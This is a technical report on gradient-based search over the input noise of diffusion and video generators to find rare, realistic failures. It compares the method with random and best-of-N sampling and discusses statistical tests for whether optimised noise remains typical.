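# Gradient-based search for rare failures in generative models, and how to keep the failures realistic

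## What is being searched for, and why random sampling misses it

A generative model is a neural network that turns random numbers into outputs such as a photograph of a cat, a few seconds of driving video, or a possible course for next week's weather. Most outputs are fine, but a few are failures, and evaluators want to find those before users do. The obvious method is to run the model many times and inspect the outputs. In gradient-based failure search, the evaluator instead scores each output by how badly it fails, then adjusts the random numbers step by step to raise the score. This method is good at finding failures, but it is almost as good at finding outputs that only resemble failures, so much of the work on it concerns keeping the findings realistic.

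### From noise to output

We can write the model as a function G(z, c), which we call the generator. The condition c is whatever the user specifies, such as a text prompt or, for a driving simulator, the recent camera footage and the car's planned movements. The noise vector z is a long list of numbers that the computer draws independently from a standard Gaussian, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. *StressDream* (Seo, Veer and colleagues, 2026) steers video models that engineers use in place of the physical world to test robots. The noise vectors in these models have about 50,000 entries for a robot arm and about a million for driving.

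Some generators, such as generative adversarial networks (GANs), compute G in a single pass, while a diffusion model takes many. To train a diffusion model, developers mix real images with Gaussian noise, at every strength from faint to pure noise, and train a network to predict the noise. To generate an image, the sampler starts from pure noise, which is z. The network predicts the noise in it, and the sampler uses that prediction to estimate a clean image, then mixes the estimate with the predicted noise at a slightly lower strength. After about fifty rounds, the sampler has a noise-free image.

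Whether chance enters anywhere else depends on the sampler. Seo and colleagues use a deterministic sampler, in which the starting noise z is the only source of randomness, so the same z and c always give the same video. Other samplers add fresh noise at each step. *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization* (Tang, Peng and colleagues, 2024) counts this added noise as part of z. A 50-step sampler then has roughly fifty times as many numbers to adjust, but it is still a function from Gaussian noise to an image, so G(z, c) still describes it.

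### Failure as a region of noise

A scorer is any function or model that takes an output x and returns a failure score s(x), with higher scores for worse failures. For the prompt "A photo of a cat", the score might be an image classifier's confidence that the picture contains no cat. SAGE, the method introduced in *Discovering Failure Modes of Text-guided Diffusion Models via Adversarial Search* (Liu, Kortylewski and colleagues, 2023), combines several such classifiers. Seo and colleagues ask a vision-language model, which processes video and text together, a yes-or-no question such as whether the coffee beans spill. Their score is the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no".

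Now fix a threshold t. The noise vectors whose outputs score above t make up the failure region, and the failure rate p is the probability that an ordinary random draw lands there:

p = P( s(G(z, c)) > t ), with z drawn from the standard Gaussian.

The value of p depends on the prompt and the scorer as well as the generator. Changing the scorer changes which outputs count as failures, even though the outputs stay the same.

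### What plain sampling costs

If a single draw lands in the failure region with probability p, then n independent draws all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n, which is approximately e^(−pn) for small p. For a 95% chance of at least one failure, this probability must be at most 0.05. Since ln 0.05 ≈ −3, n must be at least about 3/p.

Suppose p is one in a million. The evaluator then needs three million images for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure on a single prompt. At an assumed one image a second, that takes 35 days. Stopping early is risky because the chance of having seen no failures is still 37% after one million images and 13.5% after two million.

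The formula also gives an upper bound on the failure rate when a sample contains no failures. In drug safety, this is called the rule of 3. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that if an adverse event never occurs among n patients, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its risk is 3/n. So even if ten thousand sampled images are all flawless, the failure rate could still be 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a service that makes ten million images a day would produce 3,000 bad ones daily.

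Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) report this problem with a simulated humanoid that had learned to stand, in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*. The median agent of the five they tested fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Random testing needed over 300,000 episodes (3/p gives 330,000) for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall, which was more than training had used. They also compared 50 versions of the agent from different points in training. Random testing found no falls in 36 of them, so it gave no basis for choosing among those 36.

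Uesato and colleagues trained a predictor of failure on earlier, clumsier versions of the agent and used it to pick difficult starting poses. This cut the median number of episodes before the first fall by a factor of 3,100 compared with random sampling. They tested agents rather than generators and used no gradient over noise, but equally rare failures take just as many random samples to find in either case.

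Many failures are common enough for random sampling to find. Liu and colleagues took object categories that their search had shown to be brittle and counted how often random sampling produced a picture unrelated to the object in the prompt. The rate was 2.7% for the image generator Stable Diffusion 2.1, 9.2% for version 1.5 and 50.5% for GLIDE, an older model. Even at 2.7%, about 110 images give a 95% chance of at least one failure, so gradient-based search is unnecessary once someone knows which prompt to try.

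### Climbing the score

Random sampling wastes most of what it could learn. A video in which the bag tips and almost spills counts as "no failure", exactly like one in which it never moves, though the first is much nearer to trouble. A graded score keeps that difference. If the scorer and the generator are both differentiable, as neural networks usually are, the evaluator can work out how the score would respond to a tiny change in each entry of z. That list of responses is the gradient. The search draws a random z, generates the output, scores it, and moves z a small step η uphill:

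z ← z + η ∇s(G(z, c)),

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to z. It repeats this until the score passes t. One step costs more than one random draw, but it supplies a direction in all million coordinates at once, and Seo and colleagues judge the trade well worth it. The graded score matters here. The humanoid either fell or stayed up, and a yes-or-no outcome has no slope to climb, which is why Uesato and colleagues had to learn a predictor first.

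The idea comes from work on image classifiers. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) searched for the smallest pixel change that would make a network give a correctly classified image a chosen wrong label. It found a hardly visible change for every sample tried, and named the altered images adversarial examples. It described them as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image rarely hits. In its experiments with handwritten digits, optimised distortions averaging 0.058 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1 reduced one small network's accuracy to zero, while random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributed these errors to the networks' largely linear behaviour and derived a faster way to make adversarial examples.

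Searching over raw pixels is a poor way to find believable images, since most directions in pixel space lead away from anything a camera would record. *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (2017), the posted version of a 2013 conference paper, describes an early remedy that adds a term to the objective to favour points where legitimate samples are dense. The term made the search path less direct, but it could also help the search succeed, because without it the descent sometimes got stuck at a point that still failed to evade the detector.

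Another remedy was to search a generator's noise instead of changing pixels directly. *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples* (2017) starts from the noise code of a given image and samples at increasing distances from it until a generated image changes the classifier's answer. *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (2018) minimises a loss over a GAN's noise vector z, with a soft constraint that keeps z near a random starting draw. Both methods tested the classifier and used the generator only to produce images. Liu and colleagues instead tested the generator, using classifiers to do the scoring.

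### Two kinds of false finding

A search that maximises a number will find whatever makes the number large, and genuine failures are only part of that.

The first case is a scorer error, where the output is fine but the scorer is wrong. For example, the prompt asks for a cat, and the generator draws a good one in the style of a loose charcoal sketch. A classifier trained on photographs gives "cat" a low probability, so the search records a failure.

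An off-distribution artefact is an output that really is wrong, but only because the search supplied an input that ordinary use would never supply. For example, Tang and colleagues used the prompt "black duck" and adjusted the noise z by gradient ascent to increase brightness, the average value of all the pixels. After 50 steps the duck was white. A scorer that checks the colour would be right to flag this picture, since it contradicts the prompt, but the picture is poor evidence about what users will get. Tang and colleagues attribute this failure to z having moved into a part of noise space that the Gaussian almost never samples, where the network makes large errors because it was trained on Gaussian noise.

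They show the same thing in a smaller example, using a diffusion model that had learned to place points in a flat ring between 0.8 and 1.2 from the centre. The score rewarded closeness to the point (1.4, 1.4), which lies outside the ring. All the ordinary samples lay within the ring, but after 1,000 gradient steps every sample had left it.

Density alone is a poor guide to which vectors ordinary use would never supply. The all-zero vector has the highest density, yet random draws almost never come near it because they fall in a thin shell far from the origin, called the typical set. A search can leave this shell without using gradients. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) examines a tool that adds a little random noise to z in each round of testing, so z spreads as the noise accumulates. With one of the tool's published settings and the average run lengths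 in the paper's experiments (28 rounds for everyday object images, 9 for driving scenes), the probability of an out-of-distribution vector was above one half.

Both problems can be severe. Liu and colleagues ran a standard gradient attack on the noise of Stable Diffusion 2.1 as a baseline. Classifiers labeled 64.3% of runs as successful, but human annotators confirmed only 12.5%. Moreover, 75% of the baseline's failures came from noise vectors that statistical tests marked as unlikely Gaussian draws. That leaves about 3% of runs with a failure that was both real and reachable. SAGE, which adds a more robust scorer and a more stable search, reached a human-confirmed success rate of 80.7% with 12.7% outliers, so the baseline's poor result reflects its naive search rather than a limit of search in general.

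The two problems also need different fixes. A held-out scorer, which the search did not optimise, may well recognise the charcoal cat, but it will also classify the duck as white. A regulariser that penalises unlikely noise keeps z away from the white duck but does not prevent the charcoal cat.

### Two meanings of "realistic"

What makes a failure realistic depends on which system is under test.

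When the model being tested is the generator itself, a failure is realistic if ordinary sampling could produce it, however strange the image looks. Liu and colleagues found noise vectors that pass for ordinary Gaussian draws but make Stable Diffusion turn "A photo of a cat" into a distorted image. These vectors form connected regions rather than isolated points, and random sampling sometimes produces the same kind of distortion, so the failure is realistic even though no such animal exists. The search should therefore constrain the inputs, so that the noise vector z looks like a random draw and the prompt looks like something a person would type. Requiring the images to look natural as well would exclude the distortions that matter. Liu and colleagues did train a classifier to separate distorted images from natural ones, but they used it only when searching for natural-looking images that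 omit the object.

When the generator serves as a simulator for testing another system, a failure is realistic if the scene could occur in the world. In one of Seo and colleagues' examples, a robot arm can drop an open bag from high above a table or place it close to the surface. A tester would learn nothing about either choice from a video in which the contents fall through the tabletop. Here the constraint has to apply to the scene itself, for instance through a learned prior, a probability distribution fitted to real scenes that gives implausible ones low probability. Ordinary noise helps, because the generator learned from real footage, but it doesn't guarantee a realistic scene. A generator that has learned friction badly will produce impossible skids from ordinary noise, and a noise vector that no sampler would draw might still produce a realistic traffic jam.

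It is easy to test classifiers while applying a standard of realism that covers only the generator's input. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) uses BigGAN, an image generator, to make single pictures to which two classifiers confidently assign different labels. It searches with an evolutionary method that doesn't use gradients, and it keeps z, the generator's 128 noise numbers, inside a ball of radius 11.5. Random vectors of 128 numbers have a length of about √128, or 11.3, so the limit stops z from growing much longer than usual. It doesn't establish whether the picture could be a photograph of anything.

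Seo and colleagues are in a similar position, since they define a plausible outcome as one that the learned video model supports, and that definition is only as good as the model. In a small setting where they know the true dynamics, a simulated car whose steering command reverses at random with probability 0.2, they test whether the failures they find in the model are really possible. For any planned sequence of steering commands, they can compute whether the car could end up in a forbidden zone, and they report that their search steers the video model into failures only where such failures are possible. Nobody can do that computation for real roads and kitchens, so the evidence that a scene could happen has to come from outside the generator.

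## Running the gradient search over noise

The search runs the same way whether an evaluator is testing the generator itself or using it as a simulator. The evaluator fixes a prompt or other condition c, a failure threshold t and a limit K on the number of steps in a run, then repeats this loop:

1. Draw a noise vector z from the standard Gaussian and keep a copy.
2. Generate the output G(z, c) and compute its failure score.
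3. If the score is above t, save the output, the starting and final z and the number of steps, then go back to 1.
4. If the run has used up its K steps, record it as unsuccessful and go back to 1.
5. Otherwise, compute the gradient of the score with respect to z, move z a small step uphill and go back to 2.

Most published versions of this loop try to improve images. They might score each image by a model's prediction of how much people will like it, and they keep the best image from a single run. Wallace, Gokul and colleagues (2023) presented a method called DOODL in *End-to-End Diffusion Latent Optimization Improves Classifier Guidance*. To their knowledge, they were the first to optimise a diffusion model's starting noise directly. Tang and colleagues developed the theory further under the name Direct Noise Optimization (DNO). An evaluator can reuse these methods by replacing the score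 with a failure score and adding the stopping rule in step 3.

Searching over noise leaves the generator unchanged, whereas classifier guidance, an older technique, adds the scorer's gradient to the image during denoising. This changes the sampling process, so the result may be something the unmodified generator would never produce. In the simulated-car test, Seo and colleagues found that guidance produced many crashes that could not happen.

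### Short runs and many starts

An evaluator has much less reason to keep raising the score than someone who wants a prettier picture, because an output that scores just above t is already a failure. Every further step gives the search another chance to exploit the scorer's errors or leave the typical set. When Tang and colleagues brightened the black duck, their measure of how plausible the noise was had fallen almost to zero by about step 20 of 50, and the duck was turning blue.

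Even for improving images, Eyring, Karthik and colleagues (2024), in *ReNO*, advise against finding the best possible noise vector, since it may exploit flaws in the scorers. They stop after 50 steps, while Seo and colleagues use 20 for driving video and 10 for a robot arm. Changing the objective can also help avoid overshooting. Ben-Hamu, Puny and colleagues (2024), in *D-Flow*, describe the loss (s(x) − a)², which pulls the score towards a chosen level a and penalises going past it. An evaluator could set a just above t.

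Short runs can succeed because rare failures lie close to ordinary noise. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that if a failure region has probability one in a million, at least half of all random draws lie within about 4.75 of it, and at least 99% lie within about 7.1, whatever the region's shape and however many dimensions the noise has. These distances are small compared with the length of the noise vector itself, which is about 128 for a 512-pixel image in Stable Diffusion 1.5, where the starting noise has 16,384 entries.

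The gradient need not follow the shortest route, so a real run may travel further. But the same geometry implies that a long run can end at very improbable noise. A run that has moved z by 20 units may be in a region that random sampling would reach less than once in 10^88 draws.

Restarting matters because gradient ascent climbs whichever peak is nearby. Tang and colleagues gave their ring-shaped toy model a score with many peaks. Over 100 steps, the samples gathered around many different peaks depending on where they had started, while a single long run would have found only one. *Dflow-SUR* (2025), which uses noise search to design aerodynamic shapes, also needs separate runs from distinct noise draws to get a variety of designs.

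Eyring and colleagues found no sign that separate runs all end at the same picture. They ran their search from 50 starting draws for each of about a hundred prompts and measured how alike the resulting images were. Average similarity fell slightly, from 0.77 to 0.71 for one generator and from 0.84 to 0.76 for another. However, their score rewarded good images, and a failure score with one dominant peak might behave differently.

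### Getting a gradient through fifty steps

By the chain rule, the gradient that the search needs is

∇_z s = Jᵀ ∇_x s,

where ∇_x s is the gradient of the score with respect to the output, and J, the Jacobian, lists how much each number in the output changes when each number in the noise changes. For a generator with 16,384 numbers at each end, J would have 268 million entries. Software never builds it. Backpropagation computes the product directly by working backwards through the network, one layer at a time.

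Memory is the difficulty, because working backwards requires the intermediate results of every layer at every denoising step. Wallace and colleagues put the total at nearly a terabyte for 50 steps of a leading diffusion model. Gradient checkpointing avoids most of this by storing only the noisy image at the start of each step, which is tiny compared with the layers' intermediate results, and recomputing the rest when the backward pass reaches that step. This requires running the network a second time at every step. With checkpointing, Tang and colleagues fit a search over all 50 steps of Stable Diffusion 1.5 into 15 to 20 GB on one graphics processor.

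DOODL uses a sampler that runs two linked noise sequences, which let a program recover each step's input by calculating backwards from its output. In principle, the program then needs to store only the final result. But *DITTO* (2024), which applies noise search to music, reports that DOODL's released code makes twice as many network calls as ordinary checkpointing, and that a version relying fully on backward calculation makes six times as many. The sampler also changes the generator under test, so an evaluator has little reason to prefer it.

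### What the step-size guarantee covers

Tang and colleagues prove that a small enough step raises the expected score. Write f(z) for s(G(z, c)), the score as a function of the noise, and suppose f is L-smooth, meaning that its gradients at any two points differ by at most L times the distance between the points. Then a step of size η satisfies

f(z + η∇f(z)) ≥ f(z) + (η − η²L/2) ‖∇f(z)‖².

The bracket is positive when η is between 0 and 2/L, and largest at η = 1/L. With a step larger than 2/L, z can overshoot the peak and land where the objective is lower than where it started. The theorem averages this inequality over random starting draws, but the inequality also holds within each run, so the objective never decreases during a run if η is in this range.

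The score may rise without reaching t. The climb stops when ∇f is zero, which can happen because the score has reached a local peak or because the output has stopped responding to the noise. According to Tang and colleagues, the second case often means that the output lies at the edge of what the generator can produce. ∇f can also be zero because the score would rise only in a direction in which the generator cannot move the output. Their example is a model that has learned to place points on a horizontal line, with a score that rewards height. The score gradient is nonzero at every point on the line, but no change to the noise can move a point upward.

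A run can also stall when the scorer is too confident. If a classifier outputs the probability q that a picture contains no cat, the slope of q with respect to the log-odds is q(1 − q). At q = 0.001 that slope is about 0.001, so the search barely moves, even though the log-odds may be rising steadily. Seo and colleagues avoid this flat region by using the difference between two log-probabilities as the score.

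The guarantee also has practical limits. Nobody knows L for a real generator, and the smoothness condition is an assumption, though a reasonable one. The guarantee covers plain gradient ascent, but the experiments use Adam, an optimiser that rescales the step for each coordinate. Most importantly for evaluation, the inequality does not keep z typical. In the black duck example, the brightness score rose as the theorem predicts, but the search produced a white duck.

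### Starting noise or noise at every step

With a deterministic sampler, the search adjusts the d numbers in the starting noise. DNO adjusts roughly T × d numbers when the sampler is stochastic and has T steps. For Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 50 steps, that is about 820,000 numbers instead of 16,384.

Tang and colleagues found that the larger search increases the score faster, both in the ring example and when the score is the predicted aesthetic quality of Stable Diffusion's images. They attribute this to finer control over each stage of generation. They also show that the best score the larger search could reach is at least as high as the smaller search's, because the deterministic sampler is a special case of the stochastic one. The two samplers follow the same path if the fresh noise at each step is a certain multiple of the network's noise prediction.

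The multiple in this argument is less than one, so the substitute vectors are generally shorter than random Gaussian draws and lie inside the typical shell. The argument therefore compares maxima over all possible noise, including noise that no sampler would supply, and a higher maximum of that kind is of little use to an evaluator searching for failures.

A search over more numbers can also go wrong more easily. Tang and colleagues use Adam with a learning rate of 0.01, and Adam's first step changes every number by about the learning rate. That step has a length of about 1.3 for the starting noise alone, but about 9 over all 820,000 numbers, which is further than most random draws lie from a one-in-a-million failure. Climbing quickly to a high score is useful when the aim is a good picture, but for an evaluator using the larger search, a much smaller learning rate seems wise, along with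 a penalty on unlikely noise like DNO's.

The search should use the same sampler as the product. If users get images from a deterministic sampler, they will never see a failure that depends on specially chosen noise at step 30.

A shorter sampler leaves time for more search steps, which is why Tang and colleagues, with one minute per image, reached a higher aesthetic score with 20 denoising steps (6.77) than with 50 (5.75). But changing the number of steps also changes the generator, so a failure found with 20 steps needs to be confirmed with 50.

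### Gradients that fade on the way back

The gradient passes back through every denoising step to reach the starting noise, and each step multiplies it by another Jacobian. Over 50 steps, a gradient that shrank by 10% at each step would end up at 0.5% of its original size, and one that grew by 10% at each step would end up 117 times as large.

In practice, gradients can either vanish or explode. *EasyTune* (2026), on fine-tuning models that generate motion, reports that the product of Jacobians decays rapidly towards zero, so training does little to improve the early, noisy steps, which often determine the quality of the result. Wallace and colleagues, by contrast, needed a much lower learning rate than classifier guidance uses (0.1 instead of 30), which they attributed partly to gradients growing through repeated passes of the network. Clipping, which caps the size of the gradient, helps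 when gradients explode but can't restore gradients that have vanished.

Some of the shrinking is useful, however. If the search moves z a little way along Jᵀ∇_x s, the output moves in the direction

J Jᵀ ∇_x s.

Ben-Hamu and colleagues show that, for a generator that has fitted its training data perfectly, this matrix favours directions in which the data vary and suppresses the others. A classifier's gradient might point towards a faint speckle that turns "cat" into "no cat". Multiplying by J Jᵀ removes most of the speckle and leaves a change of the sort seen in real pictures, such as a different pose. This is why searching over noise gives more believable images than searching over pixels. In their demonstration, a search that pulled one picture of a bulbul, a songbird, towards another passed through recognisable birds of other subspecies. Real generators fit their data imperfectly, and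 the argument is weakest outside the typical set.

Exact gradients through a long sampler are slow to compute. Ben-Hamu and colleagues report 5 to 15 minutes per sample for a small image model and up to 40 minutes for large image and audio models. One response is to send the gradient back through only the last few steps, as *Diffusion-DRF* (2026) does when fine-tuning a video generator. Going from one step to four raised the generator's overall quality score from 53.2 to 55.4, with most of the gain coming early, and raised peak memory from 56 to 75 GB. The paper does not claim that the shortened gradient is unbiased. A more basic problem for noise search is that a gradient that stops four steps from the end never reaches the starting noise. It could adjust only the noise that a stochastic sampler adds in those last steps.

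Seo and colleagues backpropagate only through the scorer and apply the result directly to the noise, replacing Jᵀ∇_x s with β∇_x s, where β is a constant. To first order, this raises the score when gᵀJg is positive, where g = ∇_x s, which means that moving the noise in direction g must move the output at least partly in direction g. The method worked well in their experiments. However, it loses both the step-size guarantee and the filtering effect of J Jᵀ, so it relies more on their penalty on unlikely noise. The search is also slow, because generating one video takes several minutes and a ten-step search has to generate about ten.

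The simplest remedy is to use a one-step generator. Developers make such generators by distillation, which trains a student network to produce in one pass what the original produces in many. Eyring and colleagues built ReNO around these models, so the gradient passes through the generator only once. With the same scorer as DOODL, ReNO ran about a hundred times faster, used a quarter of the memory, and raised the score by 0.12, compared with 0.03 for DOODL. The two searches used different generators, so the score gains aren't strictly comparable.

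| Search | Generator | Time per run | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOODL, as measured by Eyring and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 2.1, 50 steps | 20 minutes | 40 GB |
| DNO, Tang and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.5, 50 steps | 3 to 5 minutes | 15 to 20 GB |
| ReNO, Eyring and colleagues | SD-Turbo, one step | 20 seconds | 15 GB |
| ReNO, Eyring and colleagues | FLUX-schnell, one step, 12 billion parameters | 30 seconds | 50 GB |
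| ReNO, Eyring and colleagues | HyperSDXL, one step, 1024-pixel images | 50 seconds | 39 GB |

Hwang, Kim and Sung (2025), in *Moment- and Power-Spectrum-Based Gaussianity Regularization for Text-to-Image Models*, also search a one-step version of FLUX, whose noise has 65,536 numbers. Another reason they give for using a one-step model is that one pass gives a much clearer idea of the final output than an early step of a long sampler.

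If the product is a one-step generator, as many fast image tools are, an evaluator can run the search on it directly. If the product is the slower original model, the distilled student is only a stand-in. Distillation may not preserve which noise vector produces which image, so a noise vector that breaks the student may still produce a good image in the original. An evaluator can still use the student to find prompts that may be fragile, then run the compute-heavy searches on those prompts.

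### Scorers without a gradient

Some scorers give no gradient. The score may come from a simulation, from file-compression software, or from a commercial model that returns only a number. The search can then estimate the gradient by trying small random changes. The zeroth-order method, so called because it uses only the score's values, draws q random vectors ξ₁, …, ξ_q and computes

(1/q) Σ [ f(z + μξᵢ) − f(z) ] ξᵢ,

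where μ is small. Changes that raise the score pull the estimate towards themselves, and on average the result is proportional to the true gradient. In many dimensions, though, a single estimate is poor. With 16 random changes to 820,000 numbers, the expected cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is only about 0.004, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 a right angle.

Tang and colleagues improve on this by noticing that only the scorer lacks a gradient. The generator is still a neural network, so backpropagation can supply Jᵀ exactly, and only ∇_x s needs estimating. Their first estimator, Hybrid-1, adds random noise to the finished image and watches how the score changes. The trouble is that the scorer now has to rate speckled images unlike any it was built for, and its answers there may mean little. Hybrid-2 changes the noise vector instead, generates a new image for each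 change, and averages

[ s(G(z + μξ, c)) − s(x) ] · [ G(z + μξ, c) − x ],

where x is the current image. The scorer then sees only images that the generator has made, and each difference between two such images is a change the generator is capable of.

The experiments gave the three methods equal time for each estimate, enough for 16 random changes with the zeroth-order method, 8 with Hybrid-1 and 4 with Hybrid-2. The tests used two scores, the size of the image file after JPEG compression and an aesthetic score whose gradient was treated as unavailable. Hybrid-2 raised both scores fastest and furthest, and the zeroth-order method was the slowest. Hybrid-1 did badly on the aesthetic score, as expected, since that scorer works only on proper images. Where the true gradient was available, using it took far fewer steps than using any of the estimates.

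For small μ, the score difference in Hybrid-2 is about μ∇_x sᵀJξ and the image difference is about μJξ, so their product averages to μ²JJᵀ∇_x s. This average is the score gradient after the same filter that Ben-Hamu and colleagues describe, so Tang and colleagues' description of it as approximately proportional to ∇_x s seems too strong. The filtered gradient still points uphill, and the filtering may be part of why Hybrid-2 works so well.

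None of these estimators helps with a plain yes-or-no scorer. Unless z is right beside the failure region, the scorer returns "no" for every small change to z, and the estimate is zero.

### Compared with best-of-N sampling

The natural alternative to DNO is best-of-N sampling, which generates N images from random noise and keeps the one with the highest score. Tang and colleagues ran it for ten minutes per prompt, which produced about 300 images. The best image averaged 6.53 on the aesthetic score, compared with 5.37 for an ordinary image. DNO reached 5.75 after one minute, 7.20 after three and 8.59 after five. On two other scores, both trained on human preferences, DNO was also behind best-of-N after one minute and ahead after three.

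High scores alone don't show which search method is better, because a search can also get them by exploiting flaws in the scorer. In *MIRA*, Zhai, Singh and colleagues (2025) show DNO raising the aesthetic score for the prompt "generate an image of a fly" until the image no longer contained a fly. They argue that best-of-N is less prone to such failures but inefficient when good outputs are rare. Their experiments compare only noise-optimisation methods, so they don't test this claim.

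The reasoning holds for off-distribution artefacts, because best-of-N never alters a noise vector and so finds only images a user could get. But best-of-N can still select images that the scorer misjudges. The top image out of 300 may well be the charcoal cat, and a larger N makes that more likely.

Seo and colleagues measured both missed crashes and false alarms, using the simulated car for which they could compute whether a crash was possible. Across 5,000 test cases, ten random samples rarely produced an impossible crash but often missed a possible one. Ten steps of gradient search caught more of the possible crashes with few false alarms, as long as the search penalised unlikely noise. Without the penalty, it reported many crashes that could not happen. In a second test, on 100 recorded failures of a robot arm, their search raised the share of failures detected from 54% to 94%. This test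 could not measure false alarms because all 100 cases were failures.

Whether gradient search or random sampling takes less compute depends on how rare the failure is. Suppose one search step takes as much compute as four plain generations, including recomputation and the backward pass. A 50-step run then takes as much as 200 generations. If half the runs end in a genuine failure, each failure takes the equivalent of 400 generations on average, so random sampling takes less compute for any failure that happens more often than once in 400 draws. For a one-in-a-million failure, random sampling would take 2,500 times as much compute as the search, though this estimate is optimistic because runs will probably succeed less often as the failure gets rarer.

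False findings also weaken the case for gradient search, because a run that ends in one uses just as many generations, and someone has to look at the pictures. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, people confirmed about four in five of the failures that Liu and colleagues found with SAGE. If a weaker scorer led to a genuine failure in only one run in eight, each genuine failure would take 1,600 generations to find.

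*Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models via Progressive Seed Pruning* (2026) reduces the compute needed per seed without using gradients. It starts with a large pool of noise seeds and discards candidates as denoising proceeds, so it uses most of its compute early. But the pool must still contain a seed that leads to a failure, so a one-in-a-million failure requires about a million seeds.

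## Deciding whether a noise vector is likely

Gradient search changes the noise vector, so the evaluator has to decide whether ordinary use could have produced the final vector, z. In thousands of dimensions, accepting z because its Gaussian density is high gives the wrong answer.

### Why nobody draws the densest point

The starting noise in Stable Diffusion 1.5 has D = 16,384 entries. Its density at z is

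p(z) = (2π)^(−D/2) e^(−‖z‖²/2),

where ‖z‖ is the norm, or length, of the vector. The density is highest when every entry is zero.

The squared norm ‖z‖² is the sum of the D squared entries. Each squared entry has mean 1 and variance E[zᵢ⁴] − 1 = 3 − 1 = 2. The entries are independent, so the variances add as well as the means, and ‖z‖² has mean D and standard deviation √(2D). Here the mean is 16,384 and the standard deviation is 181. The norm itself is about 128, with a standard deviation of 181/(2 × 128), or 0.7, so nearly every draw has a norm between 125 and 131. People call this shell thin because its radius grows as √D while the standard deviation of the norm stays at 0.7.

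The density at the all-zero vector is e^8192, or about 10^3558, times the density on the shell, but draws never land near it because there is almost no volume there. The volume at radius r grows as r^(D−1), so the density of the norm is proportional to r^(D−1) e^(−r²/2), which peaks where r² = D − 1, as Hwang and colleagues note. The probability that a draw has a norm below 120 is under 10^−28, and the probability of a norm below 5 is under 10^−19,500.

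Adding log-density to the search objective would therefore do harm, because the extra term pulls every entry of z towards zero and moves z inward, off the shell.

### A failure with probability one in a million

Suppose the generator fails whenever z extends more than 4.75 along a fixed unit vector u, that is, whenever u·z > 4.75. For ordinary noise, u·z is standard Gaussian for any unit vector u, so the failure rate is about one in a million. We use this flat boundary because it lets us calculate everything, although real failure regions have curved boundaries.

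The densest point in the failure region is 4.75u, which has a norm of 4.75. No user will ever draw a noise vector like it, so the picture it produces is poor evidence about real failures. Its norm is still useful for estimating how often failures occur.

A failure that a user might meet looks different. It is unusual only along u and has ordinary noise in the other 16,383 directions. Even along u, most failures are barely past the threshold, with 72% having u·z between 4.75 and 5. Adding 4.75u to an ordinary draw raises the expected squared norm by 4.75², or 22.6, which is an eighth of the natural spread of 181. Averaged over all the failures, the rise is 23.5. A one-in-a-million failure therefore has an ordinary norm, and an evaluator can't tell from the norm how rare a failure is.

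### What a norm test lets through

A norm test can also miss noise that would practically never be drawn. Suppose a search overshoots and adds 20u to an ordinary draw. The squared norm rises by 400, or 2.2 standard deviations. More than one ordinary draw in a hundred has a norm that large, so any reasonable norm test would pass the vector. But the probability that a random draw z has u·z above 20 is about 3 × 10^−89.

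That tiny probability is meaningful only because the generator and the scorer determine u before anyone draws the noise. Every draw extends 128 units along its own direction, so doing so is not unusual. *What makes an image realistic?* (Theis, 2024) makes the same point with coin tosses. Any particular long sequence of heads and tails is very improbable, so someone who tested for every particular sequence would reject them all.

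The distance the search has moved z can't replace u·z as a test either. Two independent draws lie about 181 apart, so z can move much further than 20 and still be ordinary noise if it moves around the shell. Moving z by 20 makes it unlikely when the direction is independent of the original draw.

### Which shifts other tests catch

More detailed tests check for patterns among the entries. Tang and colleagues split z into short pieces, by default pairs, and check that their mean is close to zero and their covariance is close to the identity matrix. They then use concentration inequalities to bound the probability that Gaussian noise would deviate as far as z does. Hwang and colleagues treat the entries as a signal and check its power spectrum, the strength of each frequency.

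How well such tests detect a shift depends on its direction. The figures below were calculated from the Gaussian formulas for this report and don't come from either paper. They show the effect of a search adding 20u to an ordinary draw of 16,384 numbers, for four choices of u. In ordinary noise, the largest entry is about 4, and the strongest frequency has about 10 times the average power.

| Pattern of u | Rise in squared norm | Change in mean | Largest entry | Strongest frequency |
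|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal on every entry | 2.2 standard deviations | 20 standard deviations | about 4 | about 400 |
| All on one entry | 2.2 standard deviations | 0.2 standard deviations | about 20 | about 10 |
| A single wave | 2.2 standard deviations | none | about 4 | about 200 |
| Equal size, random signs | 2.2 standard deviations | about 0.2 standard deviations | about 4 | about 10 |

The equal shift changes each entry by only 0.16, but the mean test easily detects it because 16,384 small changes in the same direction add up. Tang and colleagues' bound for the mean puts the probability of such a shift below 10^−43.

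Covariance tests catch smooth patterns. A slow wave makes neighbouring entries resemble each other, which raises the correlation between neighbours by about 3 standard deviations. That would be borderline on its own, but the wave also correlates entries two, three or ten places apart. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, combine such correlations with the Box–Pierce statistic,

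Q = D(ρ₁² + … + ρ_L²),

where ρ_l is the correlation between entries l places apart. With L = 10, ordinary noise gives Q of about 10, with a standard deviation of 4.5, while the slow wave gives about 108. Wang and colleagues also describe noise that repeats two numbers over and over. For example, 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on has a squared norm of exactly 16,384 and a mean of zero, but the correlation between entries two places apart is a perfect 1.

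None of these tests detects the random-sign pattern, and the direction that breaks a generator need not be a flat shift, a single entry or a wave. Testing random directions wouldn't help much, because even the best of a million would overlap so little with u that the shift of 20 would show up as less than one standard deviation.

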